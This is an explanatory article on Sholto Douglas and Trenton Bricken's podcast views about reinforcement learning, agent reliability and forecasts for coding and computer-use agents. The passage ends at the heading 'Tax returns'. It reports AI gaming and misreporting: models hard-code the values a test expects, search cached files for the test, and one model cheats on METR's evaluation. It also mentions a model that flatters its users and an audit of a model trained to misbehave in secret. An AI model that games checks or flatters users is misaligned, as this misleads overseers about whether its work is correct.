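# Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken on reinforcement learning and the automation of white-collar work

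## What Douglas and Bricken believed in March 2024

Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken are artificial intelligence researchers who have given two long joint interviews about how AI systems learn and how soon they might take over office work. Their friend Dwarkesh Patel hosted both on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The first, *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, came out on 28 March 2024. The second, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (the abbreviations stand for reinforcement learning, large language models and artificial general intelligence), came out on 22 May 2025. Between the two, Douglas left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where Bricken already worked. Reinforcement learning also began to work in language models during that time, and it went from a side topic in the first interview to a main subject of the second.

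A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It first learns to do this in pre-training, the longest stage of its training, using text mostly from the internet. In reinforcement learning, or RL, the model tries a task and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on what it finds.

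### The two researchers

Douglas studied robotics as an undergraduate and then joined the consultancy McKinsey. He told Patel that he had opened his cover letter by saying he wanted to learn what people do at work "so that I can understand how to automate work." The graduate programmes he wanted had turned him down, so he did research on his own from ten at night until two in the morning and for most of each weekend. James Bradbury, then at Google, noticed his questions online about training very large models and got in touch. Google hired Douglas, who later understood the hire to be an experiment in pairing an enthusiastic outsider with some of the company's best engineers.

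By March 2024, Douglas had been in the field for about a year and a half and was working on Gemini, Google's family of language models. He worked mostly on inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers. He also helped steer pre-training so that the resulting model would run fast.

Bricken came from computational neuroscience. In his first year of graduate school, he wrote a paper arguing that attention, the operation by which a language model draws on earlier parts of a text, closely resembles a circuit in the cerebellum. He met Tristan Hume of Anthropic by chance at a conference, which led to a residency at the company and then a permanent job. He joined the interpretability team when it had five members. The team tries to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Bricken told Patel that his work did nothing to make models more capable, and that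 the speed of their improvement kept him up at night.

Douglas had moved to Anthropic by 25 March 2025, when Patel introduced him and Bricken as "researchers at Anthropic" in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AMA* (2025), a question-and-answer episode. The exact month is uncertain, but two short online profiles, PrometheusRoot's *Sholto Douglas* and one by the consultancy Global Advisors, date the move to 2025. If they are right, he moved between January and late March.

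### Why agents had not taken off

In early 2024 people mostly used language models by typing into a chat window and copying out the result. Patel raised with his guests the common explanation that agents had not caught on because models could not keep working on a task for hours or weeks. He wondered whether longer context windows, which let a model take in more text at once, would help. Google had just extended Gemini's context window to a million tokens.

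Douglas was enthusiastic about long context. A model could now read a whole code base before starting work, which removed much of the trouble of bringing a newcomer up to speed. In one of Google's tests, Gemini had learned an obscure human language from reference material in its context. But he thought agents were held back by unreliability rather than a lack of context. "I think that's more about nines of reliability," he said. In engineering, a success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three.

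The argument is that if an agent completes each step with probability p, it completes a task of n consecutive steps with probability pⁿ. This formula holds only if the steps are independent and the agent never recovers from an error.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | Steps at which the odds fall to one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | about 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | about 69 |
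| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | about 693 |

Each extra nine of reliability makes the chain of steps an agent can manage roughly ten times longer. Patel objected that this was just the long-task problem again, since a long task is a chain of short ones. "That is exactly the problem," Douglas replied, but he blamed a base success rate of about 90%. At 99%, he said, chaining would stop being a problem. That is nearly true for ten steps, but over a hundred steps an agent that is 99% reliable at each one still fails almost two times in three. Douglas and Patel differed mainly on the remedy. Douglas thought a model only needed to make fewer mistakes on short tasks and didn't need any special stamina for long ones.

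This is also why he expected agents to arrive suddenly. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time finishes a twenty-step task 12% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 36% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 82% of the time. A modest gain per step turns an agent that nobody would trust with the job into one that many people would. Douglas thought that models in the class of Gemini Ultra and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, were not reliable enough. He thought the next increase in model scale might supply the missing nine of reliability, even if the model's error at predicting text fell only slightly.

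Bricken linked the point to a prize-winning paper led by Rylan Schaeffer on "emergent" abilities, those that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. If a test gives credit only when every token of an answer is right, a model can improve steadily on each token while its score stays near zero for a long time and then jumps. The ability, in Bricken's words, "was kind of there to begin with." Douglas agreed that one could find a measure that rises smoothly. Patel recalled that OpenAI had done so for GPT-4 on coding problems, by tracking how the success rate climbed from one in a thousand to one in a hundred to one in ten. A jump in the usefulness of agents could therefore be foreseen if someone measured the small success rates beforehand.

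The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that every error is final. If an agent gets 90% of its steps right and corrects 90% of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step is 99%, and it finishes a hundred steps 37% of the time instead of almost never. Self-correction thus adds a nine of reliability even if the model is no more accurate at the first attempt. Patel came close to this point in 2024 when he passed on a complaint about SWE-bench, a test in which models fix reported faults in real software. The models had to submit their first attempt, whereas a programmer runs the code, sees it fail and rewrites it. By October 2025 Douglas was crediting self-correction, along with memory systems, for agents that stayed coherent through 30-hour coding sessions, according to the summary of The MAD Podcast's *Sonnet 4.5 & the AI Plateau Myth* (2025).

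The independence assumption can also fail in the other direction. An agent that misreads its instructions at the first step may carry out the next ninety-nine steps perfectly and still deliver the wrong thing. By May 2025, Douglas no longer considered reliability the main explanation, though Bricken still did.

Even in 2024 the two ranked the obstacles slightly differently. Bricken, asked about his own work, wanted "a few more nines of reliability" and very long, very cheap context. Douglas thought that an agent obviously needed some context, but that a shortage of it had not been the limiting factor.

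### What they expected of reinforcement learning

Patel asked whether a company of AI agents, some selling and some designing, could be trained as a whole on a single signal, such as whether the firm made a profit. If profit was too vague, an architecture firm might use the client's verdict on the blueprints. "In the limit, yes," Douglas said. "That's the dream of reinforcement learning." With enough attempts, a system could in principle learn even from a signal this sparse, which comes only after a great many actions and doesn't show which of them helped.

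Douglas did not expect this approach to work first. He thought that in the near term people would have to watch these systems very carefully and give them the right signals to improve. Bricken raised a more basic difficulty: "you can't train on the RL reward unless the model generates some reward." If the client never likes a blueprint, every attempt scores zero and training has nothing to reinforce.

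An agent with one nine of reliability per step (90%) would complete a hundred-step task about once in 38,000 attempts, so it would learn nothing from nearly all the computing used for practice. With two nines (99%), it would succeed more than once in three attempts. When Patel suggested that future models would be good enough to earn the reward some of the time, Bricken replied that this was again Douglas's point about nines, that a model had to be fairly reliable before RL could make it more so.

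Douglas described a more promising source of training signal elsewhere in the conversation, while discussing synthetic data, which is training material that AI systems produce themselves. He thought good data was data that took a lot of reasoning to create, and that the trick was to verify that the reasoning was correct. He pointed to Google DeepMind's work on geometry. Because a computer can check a geometry proof step by step, researchers can generate proofs in bulk, keep the valid ones and train a model on them. This differs from RL because the model learns from a stock of correct examples, not from scores on its own attempts. But it provides information about what is correct that is frequent, reliable and easy to obtain, which the profit signal did not.

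Douglas was warier of scores that come from a judge. Anthropic had published a method in which one language model rates another's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. He called such methods an imperfect art because the model being trained learns to exploit the judge. Researchers use the term reward hacking for earning the score without doing the task. Douglas noted that people can be exploited too, since they tend to prefer longer answers whether or not those are better.

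Douglas thought that automating a particular kind of job required a record of the reasoning behind the work, which was missing. Finished code, for example, leaves out the failed runs and rewrites that led to it. In March 2024 he therefore already had several of the ideas in the later account, including automatic checks and the value of learning from trial and error. He gave no date by which RL would combine them, and when he discussed how agents would become more reliable, he pointed to larger models. Each tenfold increase in computing power seemed to him to add nines of reliability, while reasoning improved more slowly. He expected the next generation to be "very smart plus lots of reliability", but well short of genius.

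### The forecasts and their limits

In his main forecast, Douglas said it seemed "very clear" that "in the next couple of years" AI systems would be able to do "many of the software engineering tasks that I do" and would dramatically speed up his work. Bricken said Claude could so far write only small modules for him, but he found it "very plausible" that it could automate most of his tasks within a few years, or even sooner.

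Neither thought that this would by itself set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. Douglas thought the first constraint was compute, the supply of processing power. He compared AI research to biology, where even clever scientists must wait for cells to grow. With ten times the compute, he guessed, the Gemini programme might move five times faster. He also noted that Google had about 180,000 employees, many of them excellent engineers, but could not simply assign them to Gemini and expect proportionate progress. So engineering labour, which coding agents would supply, was probably not the scarcest input.

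Research judgement was scarcer. Douglas said that everyone in the field has a long list of ideas, and the hard part is choosing among them on poor evidence. A change that improves a small model can harm a large one, and researchers have to work out why experiments fail.

Bricken accepted this "for the Gemini team" but not for his own, where a shortage of talented engineers was a big bottleneck, so automated coding ought to help interpretability more directly than it helped Gemini. But he cautioned that in research at such an early stage, researchers can mistake a bug for a discovery, so an assistant that writes code quickly but with small errors may waste more time than it saves. That was part of why he wanted the extra nines of reliability.

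Douglas also thought the field lacked a way to check such forecasts. Most academic tests posed one self-contained problem at a time. SWE-bench came closer to real work, but even its tasks took less than an hour. He proposed sorting tasks by whether they take minutes, hours or days, and measuring how often a model completes tasks of each length. The results would indicate how far a whole family of jobs could be automated, unlike scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. He also said researchers should plot how much of a software engineer's job AI could do and project the trend forward. His proposal to measure success by task length resembles what researchers now call a time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate.

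The two men's own forecasts were less precise. Douglas's "couple of years" ended in about March 2026, but he never said how many tasks would count as "many" or how much supervision he would allow. Bricken's "next few years" has no clear end. "I wish we had recorded predictions last year," Patel told them when they met again in May 2025, and Bricken invited him to hold them accountable from then on. Asked that year how agents compared with his earlier expectations, Douglas said that software engineering was roughly on track and that he had expected slightly better computer use, meaning agents operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. His memory is the only evidence for that expectation about computer use, because he made no forecast about it in the 2024 interview.

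## How reinforcement learning began to work and what it changed in their views

When Patel asked in May 2025 what had changed since their last conversation, Douglas said that "RL in language models has finally worked." He explained that researchers now had an algorithm that, given the right feedback, could bring a model up to the reliability and performance of a human expert, but that this had been conclusively shown only in mathematics and competitive programming. Douglas distinguished between the intellectual difficulty of a task and its length. He thought models could already handle tasks of very high intellectual difficulty, but he saw only "the first stumbling steps" on long tasks, where an agent has to keep working for hours.

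### How a model learns from checked answers

The method uses a score from an automatic check, such as the known answer to a problem or a set of software tests, instead of a person's opinion. Researchers call this score a verifiable reward. For example, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a first version of its R1 model, directly from a pre-trained model. The researchers rewarded correct final answers in a set format and did not constrain the reasoning. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches.

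For each problem, the model writes a group of answers and a program marks each one 1 or 0. The training procedure then scores each answer by subtracting the group's mean mark and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It adjusts the model to make answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely.

If two out of eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each pass scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If only one attempt passes, its score rises to +2.65, so a rarer success is reinforced more strongly. If all eight fail, every mark equals the mean, every score is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. (A tiny constant added to the standard deviation avoids dividing by zero.) *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai,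 Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a dead zone, because the model learns least from problems that are just too hard for it. The model also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt passes.

This is why RL needed strong pre-trained models first. A model that solves a problem a quarter of the time will fail all eight attempts in about 10% of groups. At a 1% success rate, 92% of groups fail completely, and at one in a million, almost all do. Bricken had made the same point in 2024 about training on a reward the model never earns. Douglas now added that in RL papers from around 2017, the learning curves stay flat for a long time while the system learns the basic mechanics of its world. Language models skip most of that flat period because pre-training has already taught them enough to succeed sometimes.

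A chess experiment supports him. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on human games and then applied RL to chess puzzles. Models with longer pre-training improved faster under RL. When total compute was small, it was best to use nearly all of it on pre-training, but for one model size the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew.

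### Sparse scores, biased judges and cheating

Bricken explained to Patel why models learn less efficiently from RL than from pre-training. In pre-training, the model assigns probabilities to perhaps 50,000 possible tokens and gets credit for whatever probability it gave the right one, even if that was only 1%. This happens at every token. In RL, the only feedback may be whether the model won the game. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's method gives every token in an answer the same value. The Chinese company Xiaomi reports in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) that it trained on attempts of roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each, so a good decision early in a failed attempt can be penalized for a mistake made much later.

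Rewards had earlier come from human ratings. Douglas thought these made models more pleasing but not necessarily better at hard problems, because people are poor judges of which answer is better. He had mentioned people's preference for long answers in 2024, and he now gave the thumbs-up button as another example. OpenAI had recently had trouble with a model that flattered its users, and Douglas took this as evidence that thumbs-up clicks can be a terrible reward.

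Automatic checks are cleaner, but models exploit them too. Douglas described models that work out which values a software test expects and write them straight into the code. Some look through cached Python files to find the test itself. This is reward hacking, and it means that passing the test doesn't show that the code works. It is more common when the judge is another neural network. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for R1-Zero after finding that they could be hacked in large-scale training.

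Patel asked why faking a unit test should lead to anything worse. Douglas replied that a model might learn to "get the reward", and that the consequences would depend on the task. He expected training tasks to become much longer within a year or two, and gave making money on the internet as an example. That goal is easy to score, but there are many harmful ways to reach it.

### The revised diagnosis

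Patel reminded Douglas that in 2024 he had blamed the weakness of agents on missing nines of reliability. Douglas said this was "in retrospect, probably not what's limiting them". He now blamed a lack of context, difficulty with complicated changes across many files, and the breadth of the task. He said models could handle a very hard problem if someone had defined it well and kept the context focused, but they struggled when the work was vague or they had to discover things and try again. He said agents did well wherever someone could give them a good feedback loop.

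Bricken disagreed. He thought reliability had been the right answer in March 2024, and he said, "I still think that it's the nines of reliability." His evidence was that models did far more when a skilled user set them up well. He mentioned a long prompt for guessing where a photograph was taken, which told the model to consider five hypotheses and assign each a probability. He admitted he had not compared the results with and without the prompt.

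The two accounts overlap more than the exchange suggests. A good prompt supplies context, so Bricken's evidence supports Douglas's explanation as well as his own. RL makes a model reliable through a feedback loop, so an agent that never had one will look unreliable. The accounts differ on what a reliable agent would still get wrong. Douglas's view implies that it might do each well-defined step correctly but still fail at a vague assignment, because it would not know what to find out or notice that it had gone off course. Bricken's view is that models largely have the ability already, and the difficulty is getting them to use it every time. Neither offered a measurement that could decide between the two views. Douglas's position had changed more than Bricken's. In 2024 he had said that a lack of context was not the limiting factor, but now he listed it first.

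### Does RL add abilities or bring out old ones?

Patel then raised a study from Tsinghua University that seemed to cast doubt on the achievement. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after RL. It used mainly Qwen models, along with a Llama model, and gave each one up to 1,024 attempts at a problem.

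Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 5% and k = 64, pass@k is 96%, so a model that fails on 95% of its attempts can still score close to 100%.

The RL-trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. In one training run, first-attempt success on unseen test problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while success within 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Given enough tries at the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an original model solved 23, while its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues also read samples of the reasoning by hand and found that lucky guesses did not explain the result.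 They concluded that RL made models better at finding solutions they could already produce.

Both changes can happen together. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems, and RL raises that chance to 60% on half of them and reduces it to zero on the rest. First-attempt success rises from 5% to 30%, but pass@64 drops from 96% to 50%.

Douglas replied that the study had used Llama and Qwen models, and he doubted that the compute used for RL was anywhere near the amount used to pre-train them. He considered training compute a fair proxy for how much new knowledge a model gains. He also pointed to DeepMind's Go and chess programs, which had gone beyond human knowledge using only an RL signal. He argued that nothing in the algorithm prevented language models from doing the same, given enough compute and the right method.

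Douglas was right that RL was small in scale at the time. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts the RL compute for R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pre-training compute. When Patel asked why companies were not spending more, Douglas compared the choice to deciding when to launch a spaceship, since a crew that waits for a better engine may arrive first.

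The Go precedent is weaker. Yue and colleagues had considered it, and noted that a language model chooses among vastly more possible outputs than a Go program does. The language model needs pre-training to get any reward, but pre-training also keeps its attempts close to what it has already learned. Later in the interview, Douglas himself called AlphaZero's setting, a two-player game with nothing hidden, "incredibly friendly to RL algorithms". In the Tsinghua runs, pass@256 kept falling as training went on, so it is unclear whether more of the same training would have helped.

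Bricken gave a more practical answer. Monkeys at typewriters would eventually produce Shakespeare, he said, but real tasks offer so many possible actions that narrowing them to the sensible ones is most of what matters. This brought him back to reliability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) supports him with a further argument, that by improving small sub-tasks a model can already do, RL can build chains of reasoning the model could not complete before. If the success rate of each of ten independent steps rises from 50% to 95%, the success rate of the whole chain rises from about 0.1% to 60%. Although RL has only improved the individual steps, anyone who needs the whole task done would call the result a new ability.

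Later work has made both sides' claims more specific. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) to measure how performance grows with RL compute. Performance followed an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling, and a curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run closely predicted the second half. But the ceiling depended on the training method, and one fix to numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Douglas's claim therefore depends on his second condition, the right method, as much as on his first. However, the curves track average success on problems like those in training, so they cannot show whether an ability is new.

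Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. Like the Tsinghua researchers, they most often found better first attempts but lower coverage at 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. But on a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, RL raised first-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and coverage from 34% to 51%. They attribute these results to RL changing how often a model chooses each strategy. Favouring a common strategy can crowd out a rare one that some problems need, but RL can also favour the rare strategy and so help the model solve more problems.

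The chess experiment had similarly mixed results. On easy puzzles, RL strengthened moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it could make correct moves that had been almost absent more likely, although it also reinforced some wrong moves. In *KARL* (2026), an RL-trained agent did better with two attempts than its original model did with sixteen. This is a weak test, because the original models in the Tsinghua study often overtook the RL-trained ones only after more than sixteen attempts. Cai and colleagues raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the original models, but they first showed each model a few worked solutions from a stronger teacher. In their tests, ordinary RL lowered pass@256 by half a point.

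The Tsinghua finding therefore holds for much ordinary RL on mathematics, but it is not a general limit on RL. Douglas was right to reply that the limit is not built into the algorithm, but adding compute is not enough to remove it.

### Beyond mathematics and code

Patel asked whether there was any public evidence that the gains spread to fields where answers can't be cleanly checked. Douglas's best example was a recent OpenAI paper introducing HealthBench, a test of medical questions. Doctors wrote the questions and the marking criteria, such as whether an answer mentions a particular point or recommends a particular step. Douglas said models did very well on the test and were good enough to do the marking. As a rule of thumb, he said, a model can probably apply the criteria if an ordinary person off the street could.

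This shows how to create a check where none existed, but not that training on mathematics improves medical answers, which was closer to Patel's question. DeepSeek's experience suggests that such gains are not automatic. R1-Zero remained limited at writing and open-ended questions, and Guo and colleagues needed further training on other kinds of data to fix that. Their last round of RL, which included rewards for helpfulness, raised the score on one test of user preference from 62.1 to 87.6 but hardly changed the mathematics scores. Cheng and colleagues gave two different models the same mathematical training, and on many unrelated tasks one model improved while the other got worse.

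Companies have instead extended the checking. For *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for its largest model and used AI graders to compare attempts at the same task. The model's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. It also improved at web development, which is harder to check automatically.

Bricken's own example came closer to real transfer. A team at Anthropic had secretly trained a model to misbehave in 52 ways, such as recommending chocolate in recipes, and challenged other teams to find out what was wrong with it. The teams had three days, and one interpretability team finished in 90 minutes. Bricken then built an "interpretability agent", a version of Claude with the tools his team uses to see which concepts are active inside a model. The agent also completed the challenge, without human help. When it came across the preference for chocolate,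 it asked the model what to put in a tomato soup, and the model suggested chocolate.

Douglas stressed that nobody had used RL to train Claude for this job, which mixes science, coding and an understanding of language. The case is impressive but hard to interpret, because pre-training may have contributed as much as RL and the evidence is Bricken's account of his own tool. Moments earlier, he had said that one habit learned through RL, backing out of a failed approach to try another, was not yet "generalizing incredibly well".

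Douglas applied the same reasoning to a guess he and Patel had discussed over dinner, that AI would help win a Nobel Prize before it wrote a novel worthy of a Pulitzer. He said scientific work has "more layers of verifiability built up". Experiments and calculations can be checked, whereas judging a novel depends on taste.

Progress in mathematics fits this argument. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and its training included RL in which Lean checked its proofs. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems in the 2025 contest, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and people graded them.

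It is unclear from these results how much RL contributed, since pre-training and the computing spent on the search may also have mattered a great deal. But the results came in the field where Douglas had said the feedback was cleanest. Fiction has no equivalent of Lean. Douglas told Patel about a friend at an AI company who had some success teaching models to write but struggled to find human writers with enough taste to judge the models' work.

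## Their forecasts for coding agents and computer use, and the results

In May 2025 Patel asked Douglas and Bricken for predictions he could check a year later. They gave a date and a plain task for some predictions and attached conditions to others. They didn't give success rates, so most of the verdicts here depend on how often an agent must succeed to count as able to do the job.

| Forecast | Deadline | Evidence | Verdict |
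|---|---|---|---|
| A couple of hours of competent coding | End of 2025 to May 2026 | About 70% success on two-hour software tasks by December 2025 | Met |
| Close to a junior engineer's day of coding | End of 2025 to May 2026 | About 56% success on eight-hour tasks from February 2026 | Narrowly met, without high reliability |
| Three successive Photoshop effects | May 2026 | Good scores on general desktop tasks, but no test of this one | Probably met |
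| Flight booking solved | May 2026 | Agents still failed a quarter or more of desktop tasks | Not shown |
| No trustworthy tax filing by an agent alone | May 2026 | Poor scores on tax calculation in July 2025 | Probably right |
| Expense reports, and agents that flag their own doubts | End of 2026 | No matching test | Open |
| Full tax returns, if a laboratory cares | End of 2026 | No matching test | Open |
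| Checking agents' work becomes the bottleneck | None | A programmer's report that the bottleneck has moved to testing, but no direct measurement | Some support |

### A junior engineer's day

Douglas volunteered a forecast that between the end of 2025 and May 2026, software engineering agents would manage nearly as much as a junior engineer does in a day, which he also put as a couple of hours of "quite competent, independent work". He may have thought of these as the same amount of work, since a good engineer can finish in two hours what takes a beginner all day. On a test that sorts tasks by length, though, they differ by a factor of four. Bricken agreed with the forecast but thought agents were too uneven to describe with a single figure, because they could already save a programmer a whole day on routine website code.

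METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures roughly what Douglas had proposed measuring in 2024. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled professionals with about five years' experience on most of the tasks. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts an 80% chance. Both describe the difficulty of a task, not the agent's running time, and agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed.

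The two horizons are enough to work out the rest of the curve. If they are h₅₀ and h₈₀, the predicted chance of success on a task of length t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h₅₀)^k), where k = ln 4 / ln(h₅₀ / h₈₀).

For Claude Opus 4.6, whose two horizons are 12 hours and 70 minutes, k is about 0.59 and the chance of success on an eight-hour task is about 56%. The horizons in this table come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes them from METR's data file. The last two columns apply the formula to Douglas's two bars.

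| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Success at 2 hours | Success at 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 h | 49 min | 67% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 h | 66 min | 71% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 h | 70 min | 74% | 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 h | 3.1 h | 85% | 65% |

By the end of 2025, agents could therefore complete two-hour tasks half the time, and in April 2026 one could do so 80% of the time. The result for a full day's work is less clear. At the end of 2025, no model that METR had measured could complete eight-hour tasks half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 could from February 2026, inside Douglas's window, but no model came near 80%. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR employee reviewed forecasts from 14 January 2026 only a month later and found that those for software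 engineering already seemed much too conservative.

The eight-hour result could still be wrong. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, and *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that METR's intervals are too wide to separate models of obviously different ability. METR's modelling choices matter less. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) estimates that capping task length at eight hours would lower 50% horizons by 10–15%, which would leave Opus 4.6 above ten hours. Cheating is a bigger worry. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs originally scored as successes, according to Metavert. If that share held for Opus 4.6, its success rate would fall from 56% to about 47%.

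It is also unclear whether a task that METR times at eight hours is equivalent to a day at work. METR compares its tasks to work that a new hire or freelancer could do without knowing the project, which suits a forecast about junior engineers. The timings may even understate what the agents can do, because work that takes an experienced professional eight hours could take a junior much longer. However, the tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic check. METR found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole, and most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

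One of METR's examples bears on Douglas and Bricken's disagreement about reliability. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an even chance of failing at random, six in a row would fail only 1.6% of the time. The consistent failures therefore look more like tasks the agent couldn't do as METR had set them up, which supports Douglas's view. The mixed results are what one would expect if Bricken is right. Nobody can yet measure reliability at 99% or above with these tasks, because estimating a 99% time horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

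METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the task suite as nearly saturated, and only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. In June METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR endorsed none of these figures. As of October, Metavert had found no METR horizon for any newer frontier model, so there is no reliable measure of how much agents have improved since the spring.

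Douglas described his own use of coding agents in an interview that he and an Anthropic colleague, Nicholas Marwell, recorded with the investor Joe Lonsdale in August 2026. Lonsdale released it on 2 October as episode 164 of the podcast American Optimist, and an abridged Chinese translation appears in Huxiu's *2万亿美元估值靠什么撑？* (2026). Douglas said that eighteen months earlier he had still written almost all his code line by line. A few months after joining Anthropic, he was instructing a model every few minutes and checking its work often, because it made mistakes and went off course. By the time of the interview, he could hand over one or even two days of work and the project would progress as if he had an extra junior colleague. Several agents were working for him while he talked.

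By that account, agents had met the standard Douglas set in 2025. But he was describing his employer's product as he uses it in his own research, and he gave no failure rate.

A day or two of work could also mean one long problem or a series of short ones. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand one-hour tasks. It considers a long task to be one that is hard to split up, such as debugging a system in which each fix reveals a new fault. Douglas said only that his agents were helping with research on reinforcement learning, which could involve either kind of work.

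### Photoshop, flights and the escape patch

Patel doubted the forecast for computer use more than the one for coding. The demonstrations he had seen were poor, and he wondered whether the field was where language models had been in 2007. By then, Google researchers had trained an n-gram model, which predicts the next word from counts of short phrases, on two trillion tokens. The general idea was right, but useful chatbots still needed new techniques and far more computing power. Patel suggested that computer use might be as far off as chatbots were then. Real jobs also involve interruptions and changing priorities.

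Douglas thought models already had the abilities needed for computer use. They could take in a screen as tokens, locate objects in an image and reason about difficult ideas. The only difference he saw was that computer use is "slightly harder to pose into these feedback loops than math and coding". He attributed the delay to priorities, since coding was more valuable and easier to improve, and the laboratories were short of people. He said researchers also preferred to work on what they considered intelligent, so they respected a model that beat them at competition mathematics but didn't care about one that beat them at Excel.

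Patel suspected that computer use still needed inventions, while Douglas thought it needed mostly effort. Patel asked whether, by May 2026, he could tell an agent to open Photoshop and apply three effects in a row, some of which involved selecting a particular photo. Douglas said "Totally", and gave the same answer when Patel asked if flight booking would be "totally solved". Bricken thought agents could nearly plan a weekend away already. An early internal demo had planned a camping trip for him on what he recalled as a US government booking site. He said agents still lacked, again, the nines of reliability on an internet full of cookie banners and other obstacles.

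The nearest test before the deadline is OSWorld-Verified, in which agents operate ordinary desktop programs, including GIMP, a free image editor similar to Photoshop. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 completed 75.0% of the tasks, slightly more than the 72.4% people completed. On a later version of the test, OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model METR was testing a month after the deadline. Sol took about 75 minutes per task in a simulation of real response times. The GPT-6 Astra model, released in September, scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task.

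The Photoshop forecast probably came true in the sense that an agent could often make Patel's three edits, though these scores average over many programs and don't include that sequence. An agent that gets each edit right 90% of the time would complete all three 73% of the time. For booking flights, "totally solved" is a much higher bar, and an agent that fails on a quarter of ordinary desktop tasks has not obviously reached it. Booking flights may be easier than the average task, or harder once logins, payments and changing prices are involved. OpenAI also says that Astra, with updated software around it, completes tasks on the web-browsing test Mind2Web 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol. That speed makes an agent more convenient but doesn't show that its bookings are correct.

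Some researchers think that computing power for AI can keep growing quickly only until about 2030, so if human-level AI hasn't arrived by then, it may take much longer. Patel asked whether the world would be on this slower path if even "weakly robust" computer-use agents were missing in May 2026. Douglas said he would be "extremely surprised" if they were. He would take it as a sign that something about computer use was "strangely difficult" and would lengthen his timeline, though perhaps not as far as the slower path implies.

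He allowed himself one exception, which he called "my one escape patch". If coding had advanced quickly and computer use was still bad, the laboratories might have put all their people and money into coding. He didn't expect this, because computer use seemed valuable enough for them to care about. Still, the exception covered the result that would have counted against his forecast. Outsiders can't see how a laboratory divides its effort, so they would have struggled to tell whether computer use was difficult or the laboratories had neglected it.

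Douglas didn't need the exception. Agents that complete two thirds to three quarters of varied desktop tasks are at least weakly robust, and computer use was commercially important enough that OpenAI advertised Astra as the best in the world at it. Patel's comparison with 2007 looks too pessimistic.

### Tax returns

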